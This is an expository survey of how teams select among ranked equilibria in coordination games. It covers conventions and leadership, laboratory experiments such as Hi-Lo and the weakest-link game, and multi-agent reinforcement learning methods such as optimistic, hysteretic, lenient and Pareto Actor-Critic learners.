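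The result holds for any finite number of players and for random turns, as long as no two players can move at the same time. But it depends on how patient the players are and on their interests being perfectly aligned. If the players are impatient, the team can get stuck in any equilibrium where each player would lose if they alone left it, just as in the one-shot game. If they care only about their average payoff over an endless future, a one-period loss from leaving the best joint action doesn't matter to them, and the argument for Proposition 8 fails. Lagunoff and Matsui also point to a theorem by Prajit Dutta, which implies that if the players' interests differ even slightly, very patient players can again sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than they can guarantee alone. This is because a player can then punish a partner without suffering equally. Moderate patience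 still secures the best outcome if that outcome is much better than the rest. It is enough for the second-highest payoff to be less than 40 per cent of the way from the lowest to the highest.

Calcagno, Lovo and colleagues (2013) found a version that works even when players' payoffs differ. Before a deadline, each player gets random opportunities to revise a planned action, and only the plans in force at the deadline count. In two-player games where one joint action is best for both, that joint action is the only equilibrium outcome. This result covers the Stag Hunt, where Dutta's theorem still allows poor outcomes. The procedure works because a player can switch early enough for the partner to follow. Suppose two players have planned (b, b) in the climbing game and each gets one opportunity a minute on average. Player 1 can safely switch to a if the partner has at least a 37/41 chance of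 a further opportunity before the deadline, which means at least about 2.3 minutes must remain.

### Conventions and leaders

Most teams lack the time and patience for a long procedure, so they use a convention, a rule that everyone follows and expects the others to follow. A convention requires no messages and hardly any thought. In the penalty game, for example, players who choose the alphabetically first of the best equilibria do as well as they would with a planner.

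But conventions rarely suit the particular situation. Farrell and Rabin suppose that the restaurant by the station is the obvious meeting point for people who have forgotten to arrange one. Two colleagues who rely on it get 1 each, but they would get 3 each by talking. A bad convention also lasts, since nobody gains by dropping it alone. And players who follow a convention don't act on what they have just learned. Two rescuers who always go left average 0, however good their signals are.

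Using a leader requires a little more of the team, since somebody has to speak or move first and the others have to pay attention. Kim and Sobel show that their evolutionary result still holds if only one side can send messages, and having a single speaker also prevents conflicting announcements.

A team that follows one leader ignores what the followers know. Suppose nine rescuers each have a signal that is correct 80 per cent of the time, with the same scores of 10 and −10 for entering the right or wrong door together. If they follow one leader's signal, they average 6. If they go with the majority of all nine signals, they choose the right door 98 per cent of the time and average 9.6.

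Leadership is also vulnerable to lost messages, especially when a partial response is worse than none. Among the three colleagues deciding whether to switch to a new procedure, the team gets −20 if only two of them switch. Suppose one announces the switch and makes it, and each of the others misses the announcement with probability $\varepsilon$ and carries on as before. The team's expected payoff is then $10 - 60\varepsilon + 54\varepsilon^2$, compared with 5 for staying with the old procedure. The leader should therefore announce the switch only if each colleague is at least 91 per cent likely to hear the announcement.

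## What people do in experiments

In experiments, people usually play these games without any procedure to guide them to the best equilibrium. They sit apart, see the payoffs, choose without talking, and earn money that depends on everyone's choices. Some experiments use true team games. Others, including the most famous, can pay players different amounts for the same joint action, so a poor result may come from a conflict of interest.

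### Hi-Lo and equally good options

*Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) tested Hi-Lo, and according to Gold and Colman virtually all players choose High. Their choices don't show how they reasoned, since both team reasoning and a best reply to a partner who tosses a coin lead to High.

Another game from the same experiments is closer to the penalty game. Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal Points Revisited*, describe it as a choice among three options worth 10 and one worth 9. Both players win the amount if they pick the same option, and nothing if they don't. The most common choice was the 9. If both players pick one of the 10s at random, they match one time in three and average 3.33, but if both pick the 9, they always get 9. Programs trained with Other-Play also reached the dominated equilibrium in the lever game, but people did so without any training.

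People can also coordinate when the payoffs don't favor any option. Asked to pick the same car brand out of Ford, Ferrari, Porsche and Jaguar, they most often chose Ford. One explanation is that they sorted the brands into ordinary and luxury, and chose Ford because it was the only ordinary one. Picking whatever comes to mind would not help them match as well. In a 1994 study by Judith Mehta and others, people who had to name the same whole number as a partner tended to say 1, but 1 was not the most common answer when people could name any number they liked.

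Bardsley and colleagues tested whether people coordinate by team reasoning or as cognitive hierarchy theory predicts. In that theory, a relative of level-*k* reasoning, each player best responds to a mixture of less sophisticated players. One of their two experiments strongly supported team reasoning, and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory.

### A team game with losses

Bardsley and Ule looked for a team game in which team reasoning and a best reply to a random partner lead to different choices. They took one from Herbert Gintis, who had suggested that team reasoning would fail badly in it. Two players each choose a whole number from 1 to 10. If the numbers match, both players win that number of units. If they differ, both lose the larger number. Every match is an equilibrium, and the best one gives each player 10 units. But against a partner who picks at random, 10 is the worst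 choice and loses 8 units on average. The best choices are 2 and 3, which lose 5.2 on average.

Forty-four people played this game at the University of Amsterdam. Each started with 30 units, worth half a euro apiece, to cover any losses. With a human partner, 28 of them (64 per cent) chose 10 and only 7 per cent chose 2 or 3. In another condition, where a computer picked one partner's number at random and the other partner knew this, only six people chose 10. Most of those who chose 10 with a human partner were therefore not assuming that their partner chose at random.

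In this group, 64 per cent chose 10, but two people picked at random would both have chosen it only 40 per cent of the time, so many teams would miss the best payoff. Against these partners, 10 was the only choice that earned money on average, about €1.30, yet 16 people chose something else.

The choices of 10 count against the theory that people coordinate by replying to a partner they expect to choose at random. They are weaker evidence for team reasoning, because Stackelberg reasoners would also choose 10, and so would players who assume that everyone aims for the best equilibrium.

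Bardsley and Ule suspected that people would expect their partners to choose more randomly if the best number were harder to find. In a second experiment they kept the ten numbers and the losses but changed what a match was worth. In the easiest version, matching on a prime number paid its face value and any other match paid half, so the best number was 7. In the other two versions, players had to work out 8!/7!, which is 8, or the exponent that turns 9 into 59,049, which is 5. Each player chose once with a human partner and once with a partner for whom the computer picked the best number.

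| Best number | Players | Chose it with a human partner | Chose it when the computer was sure to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 30 | 14 | 17 |
| 8 | 28 | 14 | 12 |
| 5 | 32 | 16 | 15 |

Over the three versions, 44 of the 90 players chose the best number in each condition. Doubt about the partner cannot explain why players missed it in the computer condition, so many probably did not work out the answer. Doubt did have some effect, since 26 of the 35 players who changed their number between the two conditions chose a lower one with the human partner. But 83 per cent of those who found the best number in the computer condition also chose it with a person. People had not chosen 10 earlier just because it is a prominent number, since the most common choice in this experiment moved to 7, 8 and 5.

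### The weakest-link game

The best-known experiments on ranked equilibria are those of the economists Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, gives their designs and results. In one game, each of $n$ players chooses an effort $e_i$ from 1 to 7 and earns, in dollars,

$$0.60 + 0.20\,\min(e_1, \dots, e_n) - b\,e_i.$$

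The group's output depends on the lowest effort any member chooses, and each player pays $b$ per unit of their own effort. When $b = 0$, everybody earns the same, so this is a team game. When $b = 0.10$, earnings can differ because each player pays for their own effort. With $b = 0.10$, the equilibria are the joint actions in which all players choose the same effort, and each player earns from $0.70 at effort 1 to $1.30 at effort 7.

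Students at Texas A&M University played for several rounds and learned the lowest effort in their group after each one. The large groups first played with costly effort. Some of these groups then played with free effort, followed by costly effort again. After that, some of the same students played in pairs.

| Group | Cost per unit of effort | What the players did |
|---|---|---|
| 14 to 16 players | $0.10 | Efforts varied widely at first; 72% reached effort 1 within ten rounds |
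| 14 to 16 players | 0 | 84% chose effort 7 at once; 96% reached it by the fifth round |
| 14 to 16 players | $0.10 again | 84% reached effort 1 within five rounds |
| The same two players each round | $0.10 | 90% reached effort 7 within seven rounds |
| A new partner each round | $0.10 | No clear trend |

The large groups with costly effort ended up near the worst equilibrium, although many joint actions that are not equilibria pay every player more than that equilibrium does. If everyone in a group of 15 chooses 5, 6 or 7, in any combination, every player earns at least $0.90. There are about 14 million such combinations, and only three are equilibria.

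The students evidently understood the game, because they chose the highest effort when it was free. But once effort cost money again, groups that had just worked at or near full effort lowered their effort within five rounds.

A student needs more confidence in each of the others to choose full effort in a large group than in a pair. Suppose a student in a group of 15 thinks that each of the others will independently choose 7 with probability $q$, and 1 otherwise. Effort 7 earns $1.30 if all 14 others choose 7 and $0.10 if anyone does not, while effort 1 earns $0.70 for certain. Effort 7 has the higher expected earnings only if $q^{14}$ is above one half, so $q$ must be above 95 per cent. With a single partner, $q$ only has to be above 50 per cent.

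The free-effort treatment is a true team game, but an easy one, because effort 7 is never worse than any other choice, whatever the others do. Poor equilibria, such as everyone choosing 1, exist only because a player who works harder alone neither gains nor loses. The treatment therefore shows that people avoid bad equilibria when the better action is free of risk, but not how they would do in the climbing game, where aiming for the best equilibrium can lose the team 30.

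Making effort free gave the players a common payoff but also removed the risk. A cleaner comparison would keep the cost of effort and split it equally among the players, so that each earns $0.60 + 0.20\min(e_1,\dots,e_n) - 0.10\,\bar e$, where $\bar e$ is the average effort. The seven ranked equilibria would remain, but raising one's own effort from 1 to 7 would cost each member only 4 cents, and the student would need $q$ above 78 per cent instead of 95. On this calculation, sharing the payoffs makes a large group's problem easier but does not remove it.

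Even if each of 15 players independently chooses 7 with a probability of 96 per cent, the chance that all of them do so is only about 54 per cent, so choosing 7 is still risky.

Crawford explains the slide to lower effort as a process of adaptation, in which choices that earn more become more common. When everyone is at effort 7 and one player drops to 6, that player earns $1.20 and the others earn $1.10. The lower effort looks like the better choice, so others adopt it. This cannot happen in a team game, because a member who slackens earns the same as everyone else, although the players' doubts about each other remain.

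The difference between fixed and changing pairs suggests that repetition helps most when the partner stays the same. Players who kept their partner could use their effort to show what they were willing to do, and they would benefit if the partner responded. Those who met a new partner each round could learn about people in general, but had little reason to try to influence any one of them.

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil also ran a version in which earnings depended on the group's median effort and on how far a player's own effort was from it. The groups, mostly of nine people, settled on an equilibrium within five to ten rounds, with only minor exceptions. They stayed at their first-round median and did not move up to the best equilibrium, although it paid $1.30 and the worst paid $0.70. They did not fall to the lowest effort either, because one careless player cannot move the median.

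### When the best outcome for both is not an equilibrium

In some experiments, the best outcome for the pair is not an equilibrium. These experiments do not use team games, because in a team game a joint action with the highest common payoff is always an equilibrium (Proposition 1). They test a different failure, in which each player could gain at the other's expense.

In *Selection Criteria in Coordination Games*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1990) studied games with several ranked equilibria. Players nearly always reached an equilibrium, but not always the best one. The payoffs from an action that no self-interested player should choose affected which equilibrium they reached. The table shows how this can happen in an invented symmetric game. It gives a player's own payoff for each combination of the two players' actions.

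| Own action | Partner plays Low | Partner plays High | Partner plays Cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | **4** | 4 | 10 |
| High | 1 | **6** | 0 |
| Cooperate | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Both playing Low and both playing High are equilibria. If both players cooperate, they get 7 each, but Low earns more than Cooperate whatever the partner does. If a player expects the partner to either cooperate or choose High, Low is the better reply when the chance of cooperation is above one in six, because Low earns 10 against a cooperator. If Low instead earns 8 and High earns 10 against a cooperator, the equilibria are the same and Cooperate is still always worse than Low, but High is now the better reply however likely the partner is to cooperate.

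An earlier version of *Selection Criteria in Coordination Games* (Ross, Cooper and colleagues, 1987) reports results that fit a theory in which players start out thinking that their opponent may cooperate, even though cooperating is never in the opponent's own interest.

Colman, Pulford and Rose (2008), in *Collective rationality in interactive decisions*, tested more directly whether people would leave an equilibrium for a better joint action. They gave 81 people, mostly students, five games with three actions each. Every game had a single equilibrium (E, E) and a better outcome (C, C) that was not one. The payoffs were in pounds, and each person received what they had earned in one game chosen at random. Game 5 has the simplest structure. It is symmetric, so the table gives only a player's own payoff:

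| Own action in Game 5 | Partner plays C | Partner plays D | Partner plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | £8 | £5 | £5 |
| D | £5 | £6 | £6 |
| E | £9 | £7 | **£7** |

E earns more than C or D whatever the partner does, as defecting does in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Yet 54 per cent of the players chose C, and 80 per cent of those who did expected the partner to choose C too. Given what the others chose, a player who picked C earned about £1.46 less on average than one who picked E.

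C was the most popular choice in all five games. Colman and colleagues conclude that team reasoning predicts these choices better than Nash equilibrium does. A published comment, *Nash equilibrium, team reasoning and cognitive hierarchy theory*, argues that some players reason as a team and others follow cognitive hierarchy theory. As a rough check based on the payoffs, the table below shows each action's average earnings against a random partner and the share of players who chose it.

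| Game | Average for C | Average for D | Average for E | Chose C | Chose D | Chose E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £6.00 | **£7.00** | £6.67 | 53% | 32% | 15% |
| 2 | £6.67 | £6.33 | **£7.00** | 57% | 4% | 40% |
| 3 | **£7.67** | **£7.67** | £7.33 | 56% | 40% | 5% |
| 4 | **£7.33** | £6.00 | £6.67 | 86% | 6% | 7% |
| 5 | £6.00 | £5.67 | **£7.67** | 54% | 0% | 46% |

Of the two actions other than C, the more popular was always the one that earns more against a random partner, though in Game 4 the difference was a single player. C was chosen most often in Game 4, the only game in which it is also the single best reply to a random partner. In Game 1, where the equilibrium action is not the best reply to a random partner, twice as many people chose D as chose E. These results fit a mixture in which about half the players choose C in every game and most of the rest act as if their partner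 were random. But the pattern covers only five games and was found after the fact. Colman and colleagues explain part of it differently, by the gain from moving from (E, E) to (C, C), which was largest in Games 1 and 4.

### Money, stakes and labels

Experimenters control how much money people earn, but not how much they care about it. This matters less in a team game than in other games, because players who prefer more money to less rank the joint actions in the same order. A player's attitude to risk can still affect how confident they must be that the others will aim for the best equilibrium before they do so themselves.

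In Colman and colleagues' games, by contrast, some concern for the partner can make (C, C) an equilibrium. Suppose each player in Game 5 gives weight $\lambda$ to their own earnings and $1-\lambda$ to the partner's. If the partner plays C, playing C is worth 8 and playing E is worth $5 + 4\lambda$, so (C, C) is an equilibrium when $\lambda$ is below 3/4. (E, E) remains an equilibrium when $\lambda$ is above 1/2. Between those values the game has two equilibria, one better for both players than the other, as in the Stag Hunt. Some of the people who chose C may therefore have been aiming for what they saw as the better of two equilibria, and we cannot distinguish them from people who knowingly gave up an equilibrium by looking at money payoffs alone.

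Bardsley and Ule suggest that a common payoff may itself encourage team reasoning, because people who share the same fate tend to see themselves as a group. If so, experiments with separate payoffs could underestimate how often real teams use team reasoning, which is another reason to treat team games separately.

The stakes are usually small. Players in the weakest-link experiments could earn between $5.74 and $35.30 in a typical two-hour session, and Colman and colleagues' participants averaged £6.54 for the five games. A mistake can cost only a few cents. When the computer picked at random in Bardsley and Ule's first experiment, players most often chose 1, which cost them five cents more on average than the best choices. With so little to lose, it is hard to tell whether they could not find the best reply or did not bother to look for it.

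Labels and stories can matter more than the amounts. Before the five abstract games, Colman and colleagues gave the same 81 people four games dressed up as everyday situations. Each option gave one sum to the chooser and another to the partner, and a player's earnings were the sum from their own choice plus the sum from the partner's. In all four games the players kept the money, whatever the story. The two options that most people chose were these:

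| Story | Collective option: self, partner | Selfish option: self, partner | Chose collective | Chose selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raising money for charity | £5, £6 | £6, £4 | 59% | 35% |
| Campaigning against a test site for modified crops | £4, £6 | £6, £3 | 49% | 36% |
| Prize draw | £5, £6 | £6, £2 | 23% | 54% |
| Online poker | £4, £5 | £5, £2 | 22% | 59% |

Going by the payoffs alone, one would expect the opposite pattern. In the charity story, choosing the collective option cost a player £1 and gave the partner £2 more. In the prize draw, it cost the same £1 and gave the partner £4 more, yet less than half as many people chose it. People evidently inferred from the stories what kind of situation they were in, and perhaps what to expect of each other, since more than three-quarters of those who chose the collective option in the first two stories expected the partner to choose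 it too.

The published comment points out that these four games cannot distinguish team reasoning from ordinary generosity. Because the two players' contributions add up, someone who wants the largest total should choose the collective option whatever the partner does, without needing to ask what the team should do. Hi-Lo avoids this problem because generosity does not change its payoffs, but almost everyone chooses High, and nearly every theory predicts that.

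## What learning programs reach in simulations

The people in these experiments could read the payoffs before they chose, but most learning programs start without knowing them. A program tries an action, receives a payoff and adjusts its later choices, while its teammates do the same. Simulations show how often such teams reach the best equilibrium. Programmers can also change one rule at a time to see which changes matter.

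### Learning action values by trial and error

Most of these programs use Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error. When the players repeat a single game, the program keeps a number $Q(a)$ for each action $a$, an estimate of that action's average payoff. After choosing $a$ and receiving payoff $r$, it updates the estimate:

$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \alpha\,\big(r - Q(a)\big).$$

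Here $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the learning rate. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a payoff of 11 moves an estimate of 5 to 5.6. The program mostly chooses the action with the highest estimate, but it must sometimes try others. A common rule is to choose $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{Q(a)/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the temperature. At a high temperature the choices are almost random, and at a low one the program nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate. Programmers usually lower the temperature as learning goes on.

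Claus and Boutilier distinguished independent learners, which record only their own actions and payoffs, from joint-action learners, which also observe their teammates' actions and keep a value for every joint action. With seven players and six actions each, the independent learners store 42 values in total, while a table of joint actions has 279,936. To choose its own action, a joint-action learner counts how often its teammates have chosen each of theirs and uses those frequencies to average its joint values.

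In an unchanging environment, a single learner's estimates converge to the true averages if it keeps trying every action and its learning rate falls at the right speed. Maisonhaute and colleagues explain that the rates must add up to infinity, so that later experience can correct a bad start, while their squares must have a finite sum, so that the estimates settle down. An independent learner treats its teammates as part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán points out that this is exactly right if the teammates' behaviour is fixed but wrong while they are also learning, because the average it is estimating keeps changing.

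### The first simulations of the climbing and penalty games

Claus and Boutilier began with an easy game in which the players get 10 for matching on either of two actions and 0 otherwise. Independent learners and joint-action learners both coordinated quickly, and each equilibrium came up in about half of the trials. The joint-action learners did only slightly better because, after they averaged their extra information over their partner's past choices, their value estimates were nearly the same as those of the independent learners.

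In the climbing game, the learners first went to (c, c), which has a payoff of 5. Their occasional experiments then led them along the improvement path described earlier, through (b, c) with a payoff of 6 to (b, b) with a payoff of 7. They stayed there and missed the payoff of 11 at (a, a).

In the penalty game with $k = -100$, the learners almost always ended at (b, b), which has a payoff of 2. The closer $k$ was to 0, the more often they reached one of the equilibria with a payoff of 10.

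Claus and Boutilier state a theorem about where both kinds of learner end up. It requires that

- the learning rate falls at the speed just described,
- every player tries every action infinitely often,
- no action ever has zero probability, and
- the probability of choosing anything other than the action that currently looks best shrinks to zero.

Then, for any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, there is a time after which, with probability above $1-\delta$, the players choose some pure equilibrium with probability above $1-\varepsilon$.

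Their argument is informal, but it shows why the theorem guarantees only *some* equilibrium. When the team's joint action is not an equilibrium, one player can discover an improvement by exploring while the others stay put. At an equilibrium, reaching a better joint action requires at least two players to change (Proposition 2), so at least two must explore at the same time, and often enough to shift their averages. When each player explores with a small probability $p$, one player explores alone with a probability roughly proportional to $p$, and a given pair explores together with probability $p^2$. As $p$ shrinks, joint exploration becomes negligible long before solo exploration does. The team therefore leaves any joint action that one player can improve and stops at the first one that no player can improve alone, whatever its payoff.

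The theorem also gives no useful information about how long learning takes. As exploration falls, each shift takes longer than the one before, and a joint-action learner that has watched its partner choose c for a long time needs a lot of contrary evidence before its averages change.

### How an exploring partner hides the best action

An independent learner's estimate of an action approaches

$$Q(a) = \sum_b p(b)\,u(a,b),$$

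where $p(b)$ is the probability that the partner chooses $b$, exploration included. Early in learning the partner's choices are nearly random, and against a random partner in the climbing game player 1 does worst on average with a and best with c. This is how a shadowed equilibrium, the kind whose near misses are costly, misleads a learner.

Fulda and Ventura, in *Predicting and Preventing Coordination Problems in Cooperative Q-learning Systems*, call the effect action shadowing. They prove that a team of Q-learners reaches the best outcome if every learner ends with a best response to the others, no action shadows the best joint action, and there is only one best joint action. The climbing game doesn't meet these conditions because it has action shadowing. The penalty game doesn't meet them because it has more than one best joint action, and it also has action shadowing when the penalty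 is large.

Researchers who evolve populations of strategies call the same effect relative overgeneralization. *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning* (Panait, Sullivan and Luke, 2013) describes the payoffs of two players with many actions as a landscape with two peaks. The higher peak is narrow, while the lower one is wide, so a small mismatch between the players' actions on the lower peak reduces the payoff only slightly. A player that judges each action by its average result with assorted partners therefore favors actions on the lower peak.

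Exploration does much less harm once a pair has reached the best equilibrium. Suppose the partner in the climbing game plays a, except that with probability $\varepsilon$ it picks one of the three actions at random. Action a remains player 1's best choice until $\varepsilon$ reaches 11/19, about 58 per cent, and player 2's until it reaches 11/21, about 52 per cent. So the main difficulty is getting to (a, a) from a random start. Exploration is still a bigger problem in larger teams, because the chance that somebody is exploring grows with every member. If ten players each explore 5 per cent of the time, at least one of them is exploring in about 40 per cent of rounds.

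The schedule for reducing exploration strongly affects how often learners reach a best equilibrium. Matignon and colleagues ran plain independent Q-learning on the penalty game with $k = -100$ under seven schedules. When they started from a temperature of 5,000 and multiplied it by 0.9 after each round, none of 1,000 trials reached a best equilibrium. With the same start, a factor of 0.997 raised the success rate to 96.6 per cent, but 0.998 gave only 73 per cent. So the drop in success that Claus and Boutilier found as the penalty grew is partly due to how fast their learners stopped exploring. In the climbing game, even the best schedule that Matignon and colleagues found succeeded in only 16 per cent of trials.

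### Optimistic updating

If averages hide the best action, a learner can keep the best result instead. Martin Lauer and Martin Riedmiller proposed this in 2000. In a repeated single game the rule is

$$Q(a) \leftarrow \max\big(Q(a),\, r\big),$$

starting from the lowest possible payoff. The estimate for $a$ then rises to $\max_b u(a,b)$, the payoff with the most helpful partner. In the climbing game player 1's estimates become 11, 7 and 5, player 2's become 11, 7 and 6, and both choose a. The low payoffs that come from a partner's experiments have no effect.

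Optimism alone does not solve the penalty game. Its estimates for a and c are both 10, so two players who break the tie independently will mismatch half the time. Lauer and Riedmiller therefore added a rule that a player keeps its current action until another action has a strictly higher estimate. Suppose the team first gets 10 by playing (a, a). Both players' estimates of a rise to 10 in the same round, and both switch to a. When they later get 10 at (c, c), c only ties with a, so neither player switches. This works because both players receive the same payoff at the same time. The method provably finds a best joint policy when payoffs and events are deterministic.

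Optimistic learning can fail badly when payoffs are random. Researchers often use a version of the climbing game in which (b, b) gives a payoff of 14 or 0 with equal probability. The average is still 7, but an optimistic learner soon records 14 for b and never lowers that value. Matignon and colleagues found that optimistic learners reached (a, a) in only 7 per cent of trials.

One repair is to average over the game's randomness while still taking the maximum over the partner's behaviour. *Fully Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Su and Lu, 2024), a survey of learners that share no information, describes one such rule, called BQL. BQL compares the old estimate with the average payoff under one possible partner behaviour and keeps the larger. In the random version of the climbing game, b then scores at most 7 and a scores 11. BQL converges to the best joint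 policy if the learner can sample every possible partner behaviour separately. In practice, neural-network versions keep a single store of mixed experience, so the separation is only approximate.

### Learning more from good news than from bad

Matignon and colleagues had earlier proposed a compromise, hysteretic learning, with one learning rate for good surprises and a smaller one for bad:

$$Q(a) \leftarrow \begin{cases} Q(a) + \alpha\,(r - Q(a)) & \text{if } r \ge Q(a), \\ Q(a) + \beta\,(r - Q(a)) & \text{if } r < Q(a), \end{cases} \qquad \alpha > \beta.$$

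With $\beta = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$ this is the optimistic rule, and with $\beta = \alpha$ it is plain Q-learning.

The random version of the climbing game shows why $\beta$ is hard to choose. A learner's estimate settles where the upward and downward corrections balance, so two learners who always play b come to value it at $14/(1+\beta/\alpha)$. That is below 11, the value of (a, a), only if $\beta/\alpha$ is above 3/11, or about 0.27. But when the partner is still choosing at random, a looks best to both players only if $\beta/\alpha$ is below 1/7, or about 0.14. No fixed ratio meets both conditions. The method can still succeed because partners do not stay random for long, but the right ratio depends on how much the others are exploring.

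A different approach is to measure how far optimism deserves trust. The recursive FMQ method (the letters stand for frequency maximum Q-value), also from Matignon and colleagues, stores for each action the ordinary average $Q(a)$, the highest payoff $Q_{\max}(a)$ and the frequency $F(a)$ with which the action earns that highest payoff. It then ranks actions by

$$E(a) = \big(1 - F(a)\big)\,Q(a) + F(a)\,Q_{\max}(a).$$

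If both players keep choosing b in the random version, b scores $0.5 \times 7 + 0.5 \times 14 = 10.5$. If they keep choosing a, a scores 11, so the right action scores slightly higher.

The table gives the share of trials in which each method reached a best joint action. Each figure averages 500 trials of 1,000 to 5,000 rounds. Matignon and colleagues tuned the settings by trial and error. In the last column, every payoff is random.

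| Method | Penalty game, $k=0$ | Penalty game, $k=-100$ | Climbing game | Climbing game, (b, b) random | Climbing game, all random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | 100% | 97% | 16% | not tested | not tested |
| Optimistic | 100% | 100% | 100% | 7% | not tested |
| Hysteretic | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Recursive FMQ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 58% |

In a version of the penalty game extended to five players, optimistic learners succeeded in every trial when payoffs were fixed and in none when they were random. Hysteretic learners succeeded in 91 per cent of trials with fixed payoffs and 56 per cent with random ones, and recursive FMQ in 97 and 94 per cent.

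Lenient learning, which Panait and colleagues devised, starts out optimistic and becomes stricter instead of using a fixed compromise between the two. Each action has its own temperature $T$, which starts at 500 and falls by 0.5 per cent every time the learner takes the action. The learner always uses a payoff above its current estimate, but uses one below it only with probability $0.01 + 2.5^{-2T}$. It therefore uses about 1 per cent of these lower payoffs at first, 3 or 4 per cent after an action's 1,100th use and 84 per cent after its 1,700th.

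In the climbing game with every payoff random, the players' estimate of action b first rises towards 14. As both keep choosing b, its temperature falls and its low payoffs begin to count. The estimate drops towards 7, and the players try other actions. They have used action a less often, so its temperature is still high and they still count mainly its good results. After 7,500 rounds, 93.5 per cent of runs ended at (a, a), compared with about 40 per cent for the original FMQ method. These learners reached (a, a) in 99.2 per cent of runs in the ordinary climbing game and 99.9 per cent when only (b, b) was random. In the penalty game with $k=-10$, every run reached one of the two best equilibria, with about half ending at each.

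These figures are not strictly comparable with those in the table because the runs were longer and two cells of the all-random game differ. Matignon and colleagues left lenient learning out of their comparison because they found its settings too hard to tune.

Performance in a three-by-three game is also a poor predictor of performance in larger tasks. Matignon and colleagues had two predators chase a prey on a ten-by-ten grid, with a reward of 10 for a capture and −50 for a collision or an unsupported attack. Hysteretic learners ended with about 40 captures per 1,000 steps and optimistic ones with about 25. WoLF-PHC is a method that adjusts its policy slowly when the player is doing better than its own average and quickly when it is doing worse. It matched the hysteretic learners, although it had failed in every trial of the ordinary climbing game.

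### Pareto Actor-Critic

Claus and Boutilier's joint-action learners knew the whole payoff table, but they valued each action by its average payoff, given how often their partner had played each of its own actions. Because this made poor use of the table, Claus and Boutilier tried ranking each action by the highest payoff it could give. This did poorly in the penalty game with $k=-10$ because the players could not coordinate on one of the two best equilibria. When the ranking also took into account what the partner was likely to do, every run reached a best equilibrium.

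Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht (2022), in *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, brought the idea to neural networks. In an actor-critic method, one network (the actor) gives the probability of each action and another (the critic) estimates how good the actions are. The ordinary method raises the probability of actions that do better than average against the partners' current behaviour. Pareto Actor-Critic replaces that behaviour with the one most favourable to the player:

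$$a_{-i}^{+} = \arg\max_{a_{-i}} Q(a_i, a_{-i}),$$

and raises the probability of $a_i$ according to $Q(a_i, a_{-i}^{+})$. In a version of the Stag Hunt where two stag hunters get 4, a lone one gets 0, and a hare hunter gets 3 beside a stag hunter and 2 beside another hare hunter, a random partner makes stag worth 2 and hare 2.5. Under the new rule they are worth 4 and 3.

The critic compares a player's actions by the best payoff that its partners' actions allow. In a team game, a Stackelberg reasoner makes the same comparison, and optimistic updating also leads to it. Unlike optimistic updating, the critic keeps a separate estimate for each joint action, so random payoffs average out and the maximum is over partners' actions only. However, every critic must see what all the players do during training. Afterwards, each player acts on its own observations.

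Christianos and colleagues tested nine methods, with five runs of each, on the penalty game with $k=-100$ and on the climbing game with two and with three players. Only Pareto Actor-Critic reached a best equilibrium in all three. MAPPO and MAA2C, two widely used actor-critic methods, reached one in the penalty game but not in either climbing game. Friends-QL, which like Pareto Actor-Critic assumes helpful partners but has no separate actor, reached the best equilibrium in both climbing games but failed in the penalty game, where its players kept aiming at different best equilibria and sometimes got −100.

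It is less clear why Pareto Actor-Critic avoids that outcome. Its rule assigns equal value to a and c whatever the partner does, so in principle two players could settle on different ones. If each player had settled at random, the chance of all five runs succeeding would be only 1 in 32, so something in the training probably coordinates them. Christianos and colleagues attribute the coordination to the learned policy but don't prove it.

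Pareto Actor-Critic and Friends-QL also solved, in every run, all 21 structurally distinct two-by-two games in which the players agree on the best outcome and no player is indifferent between outcomes. MAA2C and independent Q-learning were unreliable in three of these games, all with separate payoffs like those of the Stag Hunt. Two-by-two team games are easier because their better equilibrium is also risk-dominant (Proposition 6).

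The method takes a maximum over all the partners' joint actions, whose number grows exponentially with the size of the team. PACDCG, a version that needs less computation, approximates each joint value by a sum of terms for single players and pairs. It reached a dominated equilibrium in the three-player climbing game, probably because pairwise terms cannot represent a payoff that depends on all three players together. In games with many steps, the critic's estimates also rose well above the players' actual returns when it relied on its own maximum after every step, and Christianos and colleagues had to mix in several steps of real rewards to correct them.

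### Log-linear learning

All these learners have to discover the payoffs. If players can already see what each of their actions would pay, small random errors are enough to get a team out of a poor equilibrium. In log-linear learning, one randomly chosen player revises in each round while the others repeat their last actions. That player picks $a_i$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{\beta u(a_i,\, a_{-i})}}{\sum_{a_i'} e^{\beta u(a_i',\, a_{-i})}}.$$

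The parameter $\beta$ measures accuracy. With $\beta = 0$ the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows it becomes a best reply with rare mistakes.

*Proposition 9. In a finite team game, the long-run share of rounds that log-linear learners spend at joint action $a$ is*

$$\mu(a) = \frac{e^{\beta u(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta u(a')}}.$$

Suppose the long-run share of time spent at each joint action $a$ is $\mu(a)$, proportional to $e^{\beta u(a)}$, and let $a$ and $a'$ differ only in player $i$'s action. Player $i$ revises with probability $1/n$, so the long-run rate of moves from $a$ to $a'$ is $\mu(a)$ times $1/n$ times the probability of picking $a_i'$. This is proportional to $e^{\beta u(a)}\,e^{\beta u(a')}$ divided by a sum that is the same for both joint actions, since the other players' actions are the same. The rate from $a'$ to $a$ is therefore identical. Because moves between every such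 pair balance, the shares do not change over time. No other shares have this property, because the players can get from any joint action to any other.

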